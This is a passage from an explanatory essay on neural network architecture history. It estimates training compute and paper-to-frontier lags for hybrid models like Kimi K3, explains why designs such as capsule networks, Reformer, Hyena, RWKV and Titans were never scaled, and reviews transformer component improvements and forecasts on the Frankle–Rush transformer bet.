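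6 × (104.2 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about three times DeepSeek-V3's run, a quarter of Llama 3.1-405B's, and a fiftieth of Grok 4's. Moonshot would have needed about 80 trillion tokens to come within a factor of ten of Grok 4's run.

The same calculation shows how far the other hybrids were from the threshold. The table uses Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the largest known training run until January 2025 and Grok 4 from July 2025. Nemotron-H falls between those dates, so it is compared with Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took several times 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

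| Model | Date | Active parameters | Tokens needed for frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | March 2024 | 12 billion | 70 trillion |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | August 2024 | 94 billion | 9 trillion |
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 46 billion | 18 trillion |
| Nemotron-H | April 2025 | 56 billion | over 100 trillion |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 3 billion | 2,800 trillion |
| Qwen3.5 (largest open version) | February 2026 | 17 billion | 490 trillion |
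| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 80 trillion |

The largest token count Merrill and colleagues knew of for a hybrid was 36 trillion. Even with that many tokens, K3 would fall short by a factor of two.

Jamba 1.5 Large may have been the first frontier-scale hybrid when it came out in August 2024, but this can't be confirmed because AI21 didn't publish the number of training tokens. Reaching that scale would have taken nine trillion tokens, an ordinary amount in a year when Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. The run would have needed roughly 4 million H100 hours, or $8 million at $2 an hour, which AI21 could have afforded. Nemotron-H also came close, with 20 trillion tokens, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would have counted as frontier scale before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025.

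Before these models, it was reasonable to say that linear attention and state-space models had been trained only at small scale. That is no longer true of hybrids, although the view persists. Merrill and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hybrids had been trained with up to 9 billion active parameters, but Jamba 1.5 Large had ten times as many in 2024. The older view still holds for models with no full attention. One of the larger ones, Falcon Mamba from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. RWKV and xLSTM, two other recurrent designs, have also stayed small.

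### The lags

The lag depends heavily on which paper counts as the first and which model, if any, counts as frontier-scale. A dash marks a design the model does not use.

| Starting paper | To Jamba 1.5 Large, if it qualifies | To Kimi K3, if it qualifies | If neither does (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (June 2020) | – | 6 years | over 6 years |
| DeltaNet (February 2021) | – | 5 years 5 months | over 5 years 7 months |
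| S4 (October 2021) | 2 years 10 months | – | almost 5 years or more |
| Mamba (December 2023) | 8 months | – | over 2 years 10 months |
| Kimi Delta Attention (October 2025) | – | 9 months | over 11 months |

The lag is best counted from the linear attention paper for K3 and from the S4 paper for Jamba, because those papers set out the mechanisms that later ones improved. The June 2020 date for linear attention is open to dispute, because Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed that it is mathematically equivalent to the "fast weight" networks Schmidhuber had proposed in the early 1990s. Counting from then would make the lag well over thirty years, but nobody could have built a useful language model from the 1990s version, so that figure is a poor measure of how quickly a laboratory can scale up a working idea. The nine months from Kimi Delta Attention to K3 are a better measure, although they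 cover an improved part moving between two models at one company.

The parity date is also unsettled. AI21 claimed rough equality with a good transformer in March 2024 and Moonshot claimed superiority in October 2025, but MiniMax concluded that same month that full attention was still better for its purposes. Alibaba, Nvidia and Moonshot now build their main models as hybrids, while DeepSeek has reduced the computation needed for long texts with sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selection of earlier ones. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* treats it as an open question whether DeepSeek's next model will switch to linear attention. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could also have trained a frontier-scale hybrid before K3 without disclosing it.

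## Architectures that worked at small scale and were never trained at the frontier

Hybrids such as Kimi K3 came close to frontier scale, but most other alternatives to the standard designs never did. The best known are capsule networks, built for images in 2017, and eight designs published between 2020 and 2024, mostly for language. Some performed worse than ordinary networks in tests fair enough to be conclusive. Others never got a large training budget, so their absence from the frontier is weak evidence about how good they are.

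### Capsule networks

A unit in a convolutional network outputs one number, roughly how strongly a feature is present. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector. Its length stands for the probability that an object or part is in the picture, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and tilt. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built a network from such groups. Each capsule i multiplies its vector uᵢ by a learned matrix to predict the output of each capsule j in the next layer, which then combines the predictions:

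ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ · uᵢ
sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ · ûᵢⱼ
vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) · (sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖)

The last line squashes the vector's length to below 1, so a length of 3 becomes 0.9 and a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01. The weights cᵢⱼ start out equal. The network then raises the weight of each prediction that agrees with the result vⱼ, lowers the others, and repeats the calculation, usually three times. A capsule that detects a nose therefore sends its output mostly to the face capsule that also agrees with the predictions from the eye and mouth capsules.

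A capsule network misclassified 0.25% of handwritten digits, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. When two digits overlapped, its error was 5.2% against 8.1%. On digits with distortions absent from the training data, it was 79% accurate against 66%.

Capsule networks had more trouble with ordinary photographs. An ensemble of seven got 10.6% wrong on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on that dataset. Sabour and colleagues suggested that capsules try to account for everything in an image, and that photographic backgrounds vary too much for that. They compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech around 2000, a good idea that still needed many small improvements.

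Capsule networks did not improve as expected. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule model scored 60.07% on ImageNet, when the best transformers and convolutional networks scored above 90%. A single AlexNet had scored about the same as the capsule model in 2012.

One explanation is that existing software didn't suit these architectures. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, found that GPU software ran a small set of hand-tuned operations very fast and nearly everything else badly. Capsule networks are a clear case of Hooker's hardware lottery. The best available way to run them was to assemble them from the standard operations, which moved and copied about a hundred times more data than necessary.

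Capsules also stopped improving in small networks, where slow software hardly mattered. *Limitation of Capsule Networks* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2019) proved that the standard routing methods cannot distinguish an input from its negative, showed that this harmed deeper capsule networks, and proposed a fix. Mitterreiter and colleagues then trained 121 capsule designs and did not find the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was supposed to be the method's advantage. In a network with 16 capsules in each hidden layer, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training, because hardly any error signal reached the rest. The active ones mostly sent their output to the same few places whatever the picture showed.

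Capsule networks lost to other architectures, though only in the forms that researchers built. Work on them continues at small scale. For example, *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) tests a capsule network on four datasets of fruit images.

### Reformer, Linformer and Performer

In 2020 several groups tried to stop the transformer's computation from growing with the square of the sequence length by approximating attention. The softmax gives nearly all the weight to a few keys that closely match the query, so *Reformer* (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) skips most of the comparisons. It uses a random hash function that tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket, sorts the tokens by bucket, and splits the sorted list into chunks. Each token attends only to its own chunk and the one before. This avoids building the full table of scores, which would take up 16 gigabytes for 64,000 tokens.

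Hashing sometimes separates tokens that belong together. On a sequence-copying test, a one-layer model that hashed once got 77.9% of symbols right, and one that hashed four times got 99.9% but needed more computation. Kitaev and colleagues reported that Reformer matched full attention on long text and ran much faster.

Linformer, from Facebook, compresses the keys and values of all n tokens into a fixed number K of each, so attention needs n × K scores instead of n². With 4,000 tokens and K at 256, that is about 1 million scores instead of 16 million. Performer, from Google, approximates the e^(q·k) in softmax attention with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a random function. The sum over past tokens can then be rearranged as in linear attention.

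As far as is publicly known, none of the three became the basis of a large language model. Attention took up a small part of the training compute at the text lengths of the time, so even a replacement that used no compute would have saved little. The approximations also added work that operation counts leave out, such as sorting tokens into buckets. GPUs do dense matrix multiplication so efficiently that the arithmetic Reformer avoids takes little time. *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?* (El Bellaj, Cheddadi and Berber, 2025) trained matched networks on images cut into 256 tokens. The Reformer version was slower than an ordinary vision transformer and less accurate on a 100-category subset of ImageNet (74.2% against 76.7%), though nobody expected Reformer to do well on such short sequences.

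*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) then made attention faster without approximating it. Most of the time a GPU spends on attention goes to moving data. An Nvidia A100 reads its large main memory at up to 2 terabytes a second, and its small on-chip memories are about ten times faster. The usual software wrote the whole n × n table of scores to main memory and read it back. FlashAttention computes the table in blocks that fit on the chip and never stores the whole table. It keeps a running maximum and total for each row so that it can still compute the softmax exactly.

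| GPT-2 medium, 1,024 tokens, one A100 | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than a standard implementation of exact attention but runs almost six times faster, which weakens the case for approximate methods promoted for doing less arithmetic. Dao and colleagues found it faster than every approximate method they knew of at lengths up to 512 tokens. Beyond about 1,000 tokens, Linformer and some others began to run faster. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits the FlashAttention family of algorithms with making exact attention competitive in speed with approximations.

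FlashAttention can't be the original reason, though, because it came two years later. In their paper, Dao and colleagues already reported that many approximate attention methods gave no real speed-up and had not been widely adopted. FlashAttention probably settled whether approximation was worthwhile at ordinary text lengths, but left the question open at long ones, where the quadratic cost becomes significant again.

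Facebook AI's *How Facebook uses super-efficient AI models to detect hate speech* (2020) announced that the company was running Linformer on billions of posts, and Meta still described it that way in July 2026. Detecting hate speech means classifying finished text. Each of Linformer's compressed units mixes tokens from the whole text, including later ones, so the design doesn't suit a model that writes one token at a time.

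### Hyena

Hyena, which a group centred on Stanford published in February 2023, builds a language model from convolutions. Its filters are as long as the text, and a small network generates their values, so a longer filter doesn't need more parameters. The layer alternates these filters with multiplication by other projections of the input:

zₙ₊₁(t) = xₙ(t) · (hₙ ∗ zₙ)(t)

Here hₙ is a filter, ∗ is convolution and xₙ is a projection of the input. The multiplication lets the content of the text affect the result, which a plain convolution can't do. The group reported that Hyena matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training compute on 2,000-token texts, and ran twice as fast as well-optimised attention on 8,000-token texts.

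Those experiments used models with well under a billion parameters. In December 2023 Together AI released StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes the convolutions with attention layers. No one has published a much larger model of this kind for ordinary language.

Hyena did much better in biology. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a model of DNA announced in February 2025, uses a later version of StripedHyena with 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Most of its weights are in ordinary matrix multiplications, so the usual counting rule is a fair guide:

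6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about twice the compute of ESM3, the protein model that had held the record in biology. By the factor-of-ten rule, Hyena, with some attention layers added, was therefore frontier-scale in its field two years after its first paper. DNA suits Hyena unusually well because each letter is a separate token and a useful stretch can run to a million of them, so the compute that full attention needs is a much bigger problem than in ordinary text. For language, it is fair to say that Hyena was never tried at scale.

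### RetNet, RWKV and xLSTM

RetNet, which Microsoft researchers published in July 2023, is linear attention with a fixed fade. It shrinks the running total by a constant factor γ at each step:

Sₜ = γ · Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

RetNet, introduced in 2023 by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, replaces standard attention with a layer that multiplies a token's weight by a factor γ at each later step. If γ is 0.97, a token 100 steps back keeps about 5% of its weight, and different parts of the layer use different values of γ. The largest model had 6.7 billion parameters. The team reported lower loss than a transformer of the same size and more than eight times its throughput when generating text. Microsoft could have paid for a large training run but has never published one. In 2024 some of the same researchers proposed a design whose second half uses full attention over a single shared store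 of keys and values, suggesting that they no longer expected RetNet's layer to be enough by itself.

RWKV is an architecture developed by a largely volunteer project led by Bo Peng. Each channel keeps a running weighted average of past values, in which a value's weight depends on a learned key and fades with age. The largest model in the 2023 paper had 14 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 330 billion tokens with donated computing time. Its training took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, while GPT-4 had used about 750 times as much.

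Hochreiter's group published xLSTM in 2024. It gives the LSTM a matrix memory, much like the one in linear attention, and removes the dependence between steps that had made training slow. The 2025 model has 7 billion parameters and took about 10²³ FLOP to train, when the largest runs used several thousand times more. Hochreiter told Edwards that scaling should work for other architectures too if they are given a chance, and pointed out that xLSTM's output speed stays constant as the text grows, which his team tested up to 250,000 tokens. His company, NXAI, sells the technology, but his point is fair.

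Nobody has funded a frontier-scale run in any of the three cases, partly for a technical reason. Adding a few attention layers mostly fixes the poor recall of a fixed-size memory, so a laboratory with a large budget has little reason to spend it on a purely recurrent model. The small experiments favour hybrids over pure recurrence, but they can't show that pure recurrence would lose at frontier scale.

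### Titans

Google researchers published Titans on the last day of 2024. Its long-term memory is a small neural network M that keeps learning while the model reads. For each token, the model computes how badly M predicts the token's value from its key, and adjusts M's weights to reduce the error:

error = ‖M(k) − v‖²

A surprising token produces a large error, which causes a large change to the memory. Each change also includes part of the previous one, and old contents fade. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one version that runs this memory beside ordinary attention over recent tokens and blends the two outputs with a gate.

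"Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time" reported better text prediction than comparable recurrent models and good recall over millions of tokens. Its largest model had 760 million parameters, and nobody has published a version near frontier scale. The design also needs a lot of computation, because the model has to take a small training step for every stretch of text it reads.

The simplest form of this learned memory, however, is already used in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. If M is a single matrix instead of a network, one step of this learning is exactly the delta rule used in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi K3. Whether a deeper memory is worth the extra compute remains untested.

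### Gwern's 2023 verdict

By mid-2023 Gwern had catalogued dozens of proposals for more efficient attention. He judged that ordinary dense transformers remained surprisingly competitive and that no variant had replaced them in more than a few niches. He was right about the field as a whole, although GPT-3 was already a partial exception because half its layers mostly attended to nearby tokens.

It has not held up since, at least for open-weight models. Tan and colleagues, whose employer's models are mostly hybrids, reviewed the published designs of 14 model families. None of the 6 classifiable releases from 2022–23 mixed different kinds of attention or memory, compared with 9 of 25 in 2024–25 and 17 of 27 in 2026, up to September. They chose the sample by hand, so the proportions are rough, but the increase is clear.

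They also list 11 of the strongest open-weight models as of September 2026. Only one, K2-Horizon, uses full attention in every layer. Five have linear-attention layers, and the other five limit which tokens a query can attend to. MiniMax, which went back to full attention in 2025, now uses sparse attention in 57 of the 60 layers of its M3 model. Sparse attention of this kind does what Reformer aimed to do, but with learned or compressed indexes instead of random hashing.

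All 11 models still have layers that look up individual past tokens. Gwern's verdict holds in a narrower form. Mechanisms that use less compute now do much of the processing, but none has removed the need for attention.

### Why each design stopped

| Design | Largest published model | Likely reason it stopped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | 60% on ImageNet at best | no gain from depth; poor fit to GPUs | tried and lost |
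| Reformer, Linformer, Performer | none near GPT-3's scale | little real speed-up, then FlashAttention | tried and lost at ordinary text lengths |
| Hyena | 40 billion parameters (DNA, with attention) | no large test on language | frontier-scale in biology, untried in language |
| RetNet | 6.7 billion parameters | no large test; hybrids looked better | never tried at scale |
| RWKV | 14 billion parameters | little money | never tried at scale |
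| xLSTM | 7 billion parameters | little money | never tried at scale |
| Titans | 760 million parameters | under two years old; costly to run | never tried at scale |

The table covers only published work. Google or OpenAI may have tested any of these architectures at a larger scale without releasing the result, and the published record would be the same whether a test failed or never happened.

### The survivorship problem

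Four designs published since 2017 clearly reached the frontier: the transformer (35 months, to GPT-3), sparse mixture of experts (59 months), vision transformers (0 months) and diffusion in its 2020 form (18 months). They took 28 months on average. That average excludes designs that never reached the frontier, so it doesn't show that a promising design published today should get there in early 2029.

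The 28-month average leaves out the nine designs in the table. Only Hyena has a lag, 24 months, and including it would barely change the average. Of the 13 designs on this list, 4 reached the frontier, or 5 with Hyena. The average shows how long successful designs took to reach the frontier, but someone betting on a new design first needs to know whether it will get there.

Even a success rate of about a third is probably too generous. These are the failures that became famous, with well-known authors or a striking first result. Gwern's catalogue alone lists dozens of proposals that few people outside the field have heard of, and including them would push the rate down a long way. (The hybrids and text diffusion are left out of the count because their status is unsettled.)

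The bias also runs the other way, because an architecture that has never been trained at the frontier may still be. In 1995, convolutional networks were 15 years old and mixture of experts was 4, and neither had been trained at anything near frontier scale. Titans is 21 months old, and when the transformer was that age, its largest run was probably GPT-2. Capsule networks are much less likely than xLSTM to be trained at the frontier, because they have had nine years and there is a good deal of evidence about why they fail, while xLSTM has mostly lacked a sponsor.

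## Components added to the transformer since 2018

While most rival architectures were trained only at small scale, developers kept changing the transformer. A 2026 language model still alternates attention and feed-forward steps, as the 2017 translation model did, but it uses different methods to normalise vectors, mark word order, store past tokens and update weights. Replacing one part of a working model is easy to test and undo, so new components have reached large training runs much faster than new architectures. Most of these components brought far smaller gains than the move from LSTMs to transformers.

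### What developers changed

A transformer layer doesn't replace the vector x that it receives. It calculates a change f(x) and adds it to x, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Over dozens of layers the numbers can grow or shrink until training fails, so each layer also normalises them, which means rescaling them to a standard size. The 2017 model did this after the addition. Later models normalise only the input to f:

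after the layer: x ← Norm(x + f(x))
before the layer: x ← x + f(Norm(x))

The original transformer normalized the sum of each sublayer's input and output, while the newer version, called pre-norm, normalizes only the input. The sum then passes from the first layer to the last through additions alone, so the error signal reaches the early layers largely intact during training. OpenAI used pre-norm in GPT-2 in February 2019, a year before researchers published a detailed analysis of why it makes training more stable.

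The normalisation formula also became simpler. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich at the University of Edinburgh published in October 2019, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(average of xᵢ²)

Here g is a learned scale for each entry. The vector (1, 2, 3, 4) has a root mean square of 2.74, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46) before scaling by g. RMSNorm takes less arithmetic than LayerNorm and works about as well.

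In the original feed-forward step, the network multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative results to zero and multiplies by another matrix. In February 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested versions with a gate, in which one projection of the input scales another entry by entry. The version that caught on is SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = W₃ · (swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

The swish function is a smooth curve that stays near zero for large negative numbers and close to its input for large positive ones. SwiGLU needs three matrices instead of two, so developers usually make the inner layer a third narrower to keep the parameter count the same. Shazeer did not explain why the gated versions worked better.

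The 2017 model marked word order once, by adding a position pattern to each token's vector at the bottom of the network. Rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, works inside every attention layer. It treats each query and key as a list of number pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, one pair contributes

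q · R((n − m)θ) k

to the attention score, where R is a rotation and θ is the angle per position. The positions enter only through the difference n − m, so two words three places apart have the same relation anywhere in the text. Each pair has its own value of θ. Meta later found that slower rotation helped models handle longer texts.

The changes to attention mostly made models cheaper to run. An ordinary transformer stores separate keys and values for every earlier token in each of its attention heads, which are smaller attention operations that run in parallel. In May 2023 Google researchers proposed grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads but 8 sets of keys and values, so it stores one-eighth as much as it would if each head had its own set.

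DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses each token's keys and values from all heads into one short vector and reconstructs them when computing attention. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas ordinary attention with the same 128 heads would store 32,768, about 57 times as many.

Sparse attention limits how many earlier tokens each query attends to. GPT-3 used a fixed pattern, but in DeepSeek's September 2025 version, a small scoring step picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and attention runs only on those. In some newer models, later layers reuse an earlier layer's selections, which reduces the computation spent on choosing tokens. Tan and colleagues list five such releases from 2026, in the Chinese GLM, DeepSeek and LongCat families.

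Muon changes the optimiser, the rule that turns error signals into weight adjustments, and leaves the network's design alone. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in late 2024. Most large models had used AdamW, which sets the step size for each weight separately. Muon treats the update to a whole weight matrix as one object and makes it about equally strong in every direction, so that a few dominant directions don't crowd out the rest. In its simplest form it repeats

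X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

where X is the update matrix. Each repetition moves the strength of every direction towards 1. A direction with strength 0.5 goes to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The method needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the compute.

The residual connection itself stayed the same for years. Each layer received a plain sum of everything before it:

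input to layer l = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₗ₋₁

Each layer of a standard transformer receives the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, with every output weighted equally. Attention Residuals, which Moonshot used in Kimi K3, gives each output a weight that depends on the text, so a late layer can draw mainly on the outputs most useful to it. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek proposed manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which carry several parallel streams between layers and mix them with a learned matrix. Every row and column of the matrix adds up to 1, which keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal as it passes through many layers. DeepSeek tested the method on models with up to 27 billion parameters.

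### From paper to large model

The table uses Epoch AI's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for "large-scale" models. Barnett gives the paper dates for every component except Muon.

| Component | Paper date | First large model known to use it | Model date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 26 months |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 26 months |
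| Rotary position encoding | February 2021 | PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 14 months |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 2 months |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 0 months |
| Muon | December 2024 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 7 months |

The average time from first paper to frontier-scale training is 22 months for the three oldest components and 3 months for the three newest. Part of this drop reflects faster adoption. Meta used grouped-query attention in a large model two months after Google published it. There were also many more large runs in 2023 than in 2020, so a new component could be included in one sooner. The average for the newest components is also lower because DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in the report on the model that used it, which makes its time zero.

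Some of the lags for older components are probably overestimated. T5 already normalised without subtracting the mean in October 2019, the month of the RMSNorm paper, but it was too small to pass the threshold. The rotary paper did not appear as a preprint until April 2021, and counting from then would cut its lag to 12 months. Closed models may also have used any of these components earlier.

The lags for the newer components would be longer if measured to the first frontier-scale run. Llama 2 70B uses grouped-query attention, but it was trained with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's training compute. The first clearly frontier-scale model with grouped-query attention is Llama 3.1-405B, released 14 months after the paper. That is half the 28-month average for the four architectures that clearly reached the frontier after 2017. Multi-head latent attention and Muon have no confirmed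 frontier-scale run. DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all fell short of that scale, and the developers of the largest models don't disclose whether they use either method.

### Barnett's catalogue

Barnett sorted the 36 techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 into six categories:

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting training across chips | 9 | dividing each matrix multiplication among chips |
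| Architecture | 8 | SwiGLU |
| Cheaper computation | 7 | FlashAttention |
| Training method | 6 | AdamW |
| Data and tokenisation | 4 | removing duplicate lines of text |
| Scaling laws | 2 | DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing size and data |

One of the eight architecture entries is the transformer itself, and the other seven alter it: RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary encoding, slower rotation for long texts, grouped-query attention, DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts, and multi-head latent attention. Three of the training entries also change the network's design: DeepSeek's method of balancing load among experts and two versions of multi-token prediction, which adds output modules so that the model learns to predict several tokens ahead. Counting these three, ten techniques altered the transformer without replacing it.

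Barnett worked backwards from two transformers, so the catalogue could not include any replacements for the architecture. It does show that little of the progress in these models involved the network's design. Thirteen of the 36 entries leave the model's output mathematically unchanged and only save memory or time, or spread the computation over more chips.

The catalogue also helps explain why laboratories preferred adding components. Testing one used to take very little compute. The experiments in the RMSNorm paper used about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and those in the rotary paper just under 10²⁰, a few times as much as those in the original transformer paper. By Barnett's count, a team could have developed about half of the 36 techniques with no more compute than GPT-2's training run used, or with only eight H100 chips.

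However, among techniques that needed significant compute, the amount used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. DeepSeek's papers on its mixture-of-experts layer and on latent attention used 1.2 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the latter half of GPT-3's training compute. These totals cover whole papers, and the latent-attention paper also presented a full model. Still, a company now needs far more compute before it trusts a change to a component, and a new architecture presumably needs at least as much.

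### How much the components helped

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes produced that gain. They measured each change's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss.

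The experiments started from a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text. Each experiment changed one part, retuned the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments), and measured how much compute the new version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before the layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
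| Rotary encoding instead of the 2017 position pattern | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU, an ungated activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, both before the layer | 1.09× |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05× |

No single change doubled efficiency, and together they gave less than the individual figures suggest. The group built a "Retro" transformer that undid SwiGLU, the new normalisation, rotary encoding and the modern learning-rate schedule at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one. The measured advantage was 1.33 times, or 2.7 times by a different way of reading the same runs. Including the step from an LSTM to a transformer raises the predicted gain to 21.7 times and the measured gain to 7.9 times.

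Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in its original car because the other parts no longer fit it. Similarly, putting one old component into a modern transformer hurts performance more than it would have in a 2017 model, which makes each improvement look bigger than it was. Laboratories that add up gains from separate papers may therefore overestimate the total. The estimate for Kimi K3's linear attention and Attention Residuals had to be made this way.

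To test whether gains change with scale, the group then trained families of models of different sizes, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for transformers and up to 20.5 million for LSTMs. For each family they fitted

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can go below on this text. A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

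| Design | α |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the newer components multiply efficiency by a roughly constant factor at any size. The LSTM improves more slowly, so the transformer's lead widens. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Extending the lines to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77 times, close to the 60 times that Ho's group had estimated for the same transition. By the fitted values, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

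The group then extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind found in 2022 accounts for another factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, including an allowance of up to 2 for mixture of experts taken from other studies. Together these multiply to about 3,360, which is within a factor of seven of the 2024 estimate. If this is right, the switch to transformers contributed far more than all the later components combined.

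The extrapolation, though, covers a factor of some 65,000 in compute, from about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the largest transformer in the experiments, by the usual counting rule, to the 2023 budget. The models were also poor. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to a uniform choice among 200 possible next tokens, while GPT-3's predicted loss of about 1.73 is equivalent to a choice among six. The two used different text, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

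Small errors in α also grow over such a long extrapolation. When the group changed the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's α by 25% in either direction, while keeping the predictions at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so the true difference could be smaller. Extending the lines to GPT-3's budget would imply that an LSTM needs on the order of 10,000 times as much compute to match a transformer. That would count against Gwern's view that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, but it is weak evidence because the lines come from training runs more than a million times smaller than GPT-3's.

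There is stronger evidence that the transformer's advantage grew within the range tested. The fits were close, and a 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. Other work, including Baidu's 2017 experiments, found little difference between architectures, so the question remains unresolved.

Training efficiency is only one reason to adopt a component. RMSNorm's main benefits may be speed and stability, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Grouped-query and latent attention, which the group didn't test, save memory when a model generates text. A component with a small measured gain can therefore still matter to a company that serves millions of users.

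Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a valuable new design may look unremarkable in small tests, or even do worse than existing designs, so only a laboratory with a lot of compute would discover its value. This would help explain why some architectures took so long to reach frontier-scale training. The transformer is a weak example, because it was already 7.9 times more efficient at a tiny scale and beat the best translation systems in its first paper.

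### When additions amount to a new architecture

The linear-attention layer in Kimi K3 changed the network's operations more than any component in Barnett's catalogue. It took over moving information between tokens in 69 of K3's 93 layers, which makes K3 a very different network from GPT-3. Its compute savings look ordinary for a component, though. Moonshot measured a gain of 1.16 times in Kimi Linear, almost the same as the 1.17 that SwiGLU gave in the MIT experiments.

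The difference matters for a well-known 2022 bet. Jonathan Frankle, now chief AI scientist at the data company Databricks, bet Sasha Rush, then a professor at Cornell Tech, that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. According to Tubegraph's automated summary of an interview, Frankle argues that researchers proposed countless small changes after BERT, yet developers still train something close to the 2017 design, with a different position code and only the decoder half. He takes this as a sign that the original found a "sweet spot". His description of current models was fair for Llama 2 but fits K3 much less well.

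Forecasters mostly side with Frankle, though by very different margins. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, where people bet play money on the outcome of the wager, his chance of winning stood at 64% in April 2026, up from 56% the previous August. One trader gave up a bet against him because they expected research to move from new architectures to better reinforcement learning. On nearly the same question at Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), the forecast rose from 90% with 16 forecasters to 98% with 19 by November 2025.

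The two forecasts are 34 points apart even though they cover the same event. The Metaculus group is tiny, and play-money traders have little reason to correct a price when the market pays out months later. But some of the gap probably comes from uncertainty about the term "Transformer-like", which the wager doesn't define. One Manifold commenter who asked Rush reported that a mixture-of-experts model counts if its experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba, and the page shows no ruling from either bettor.

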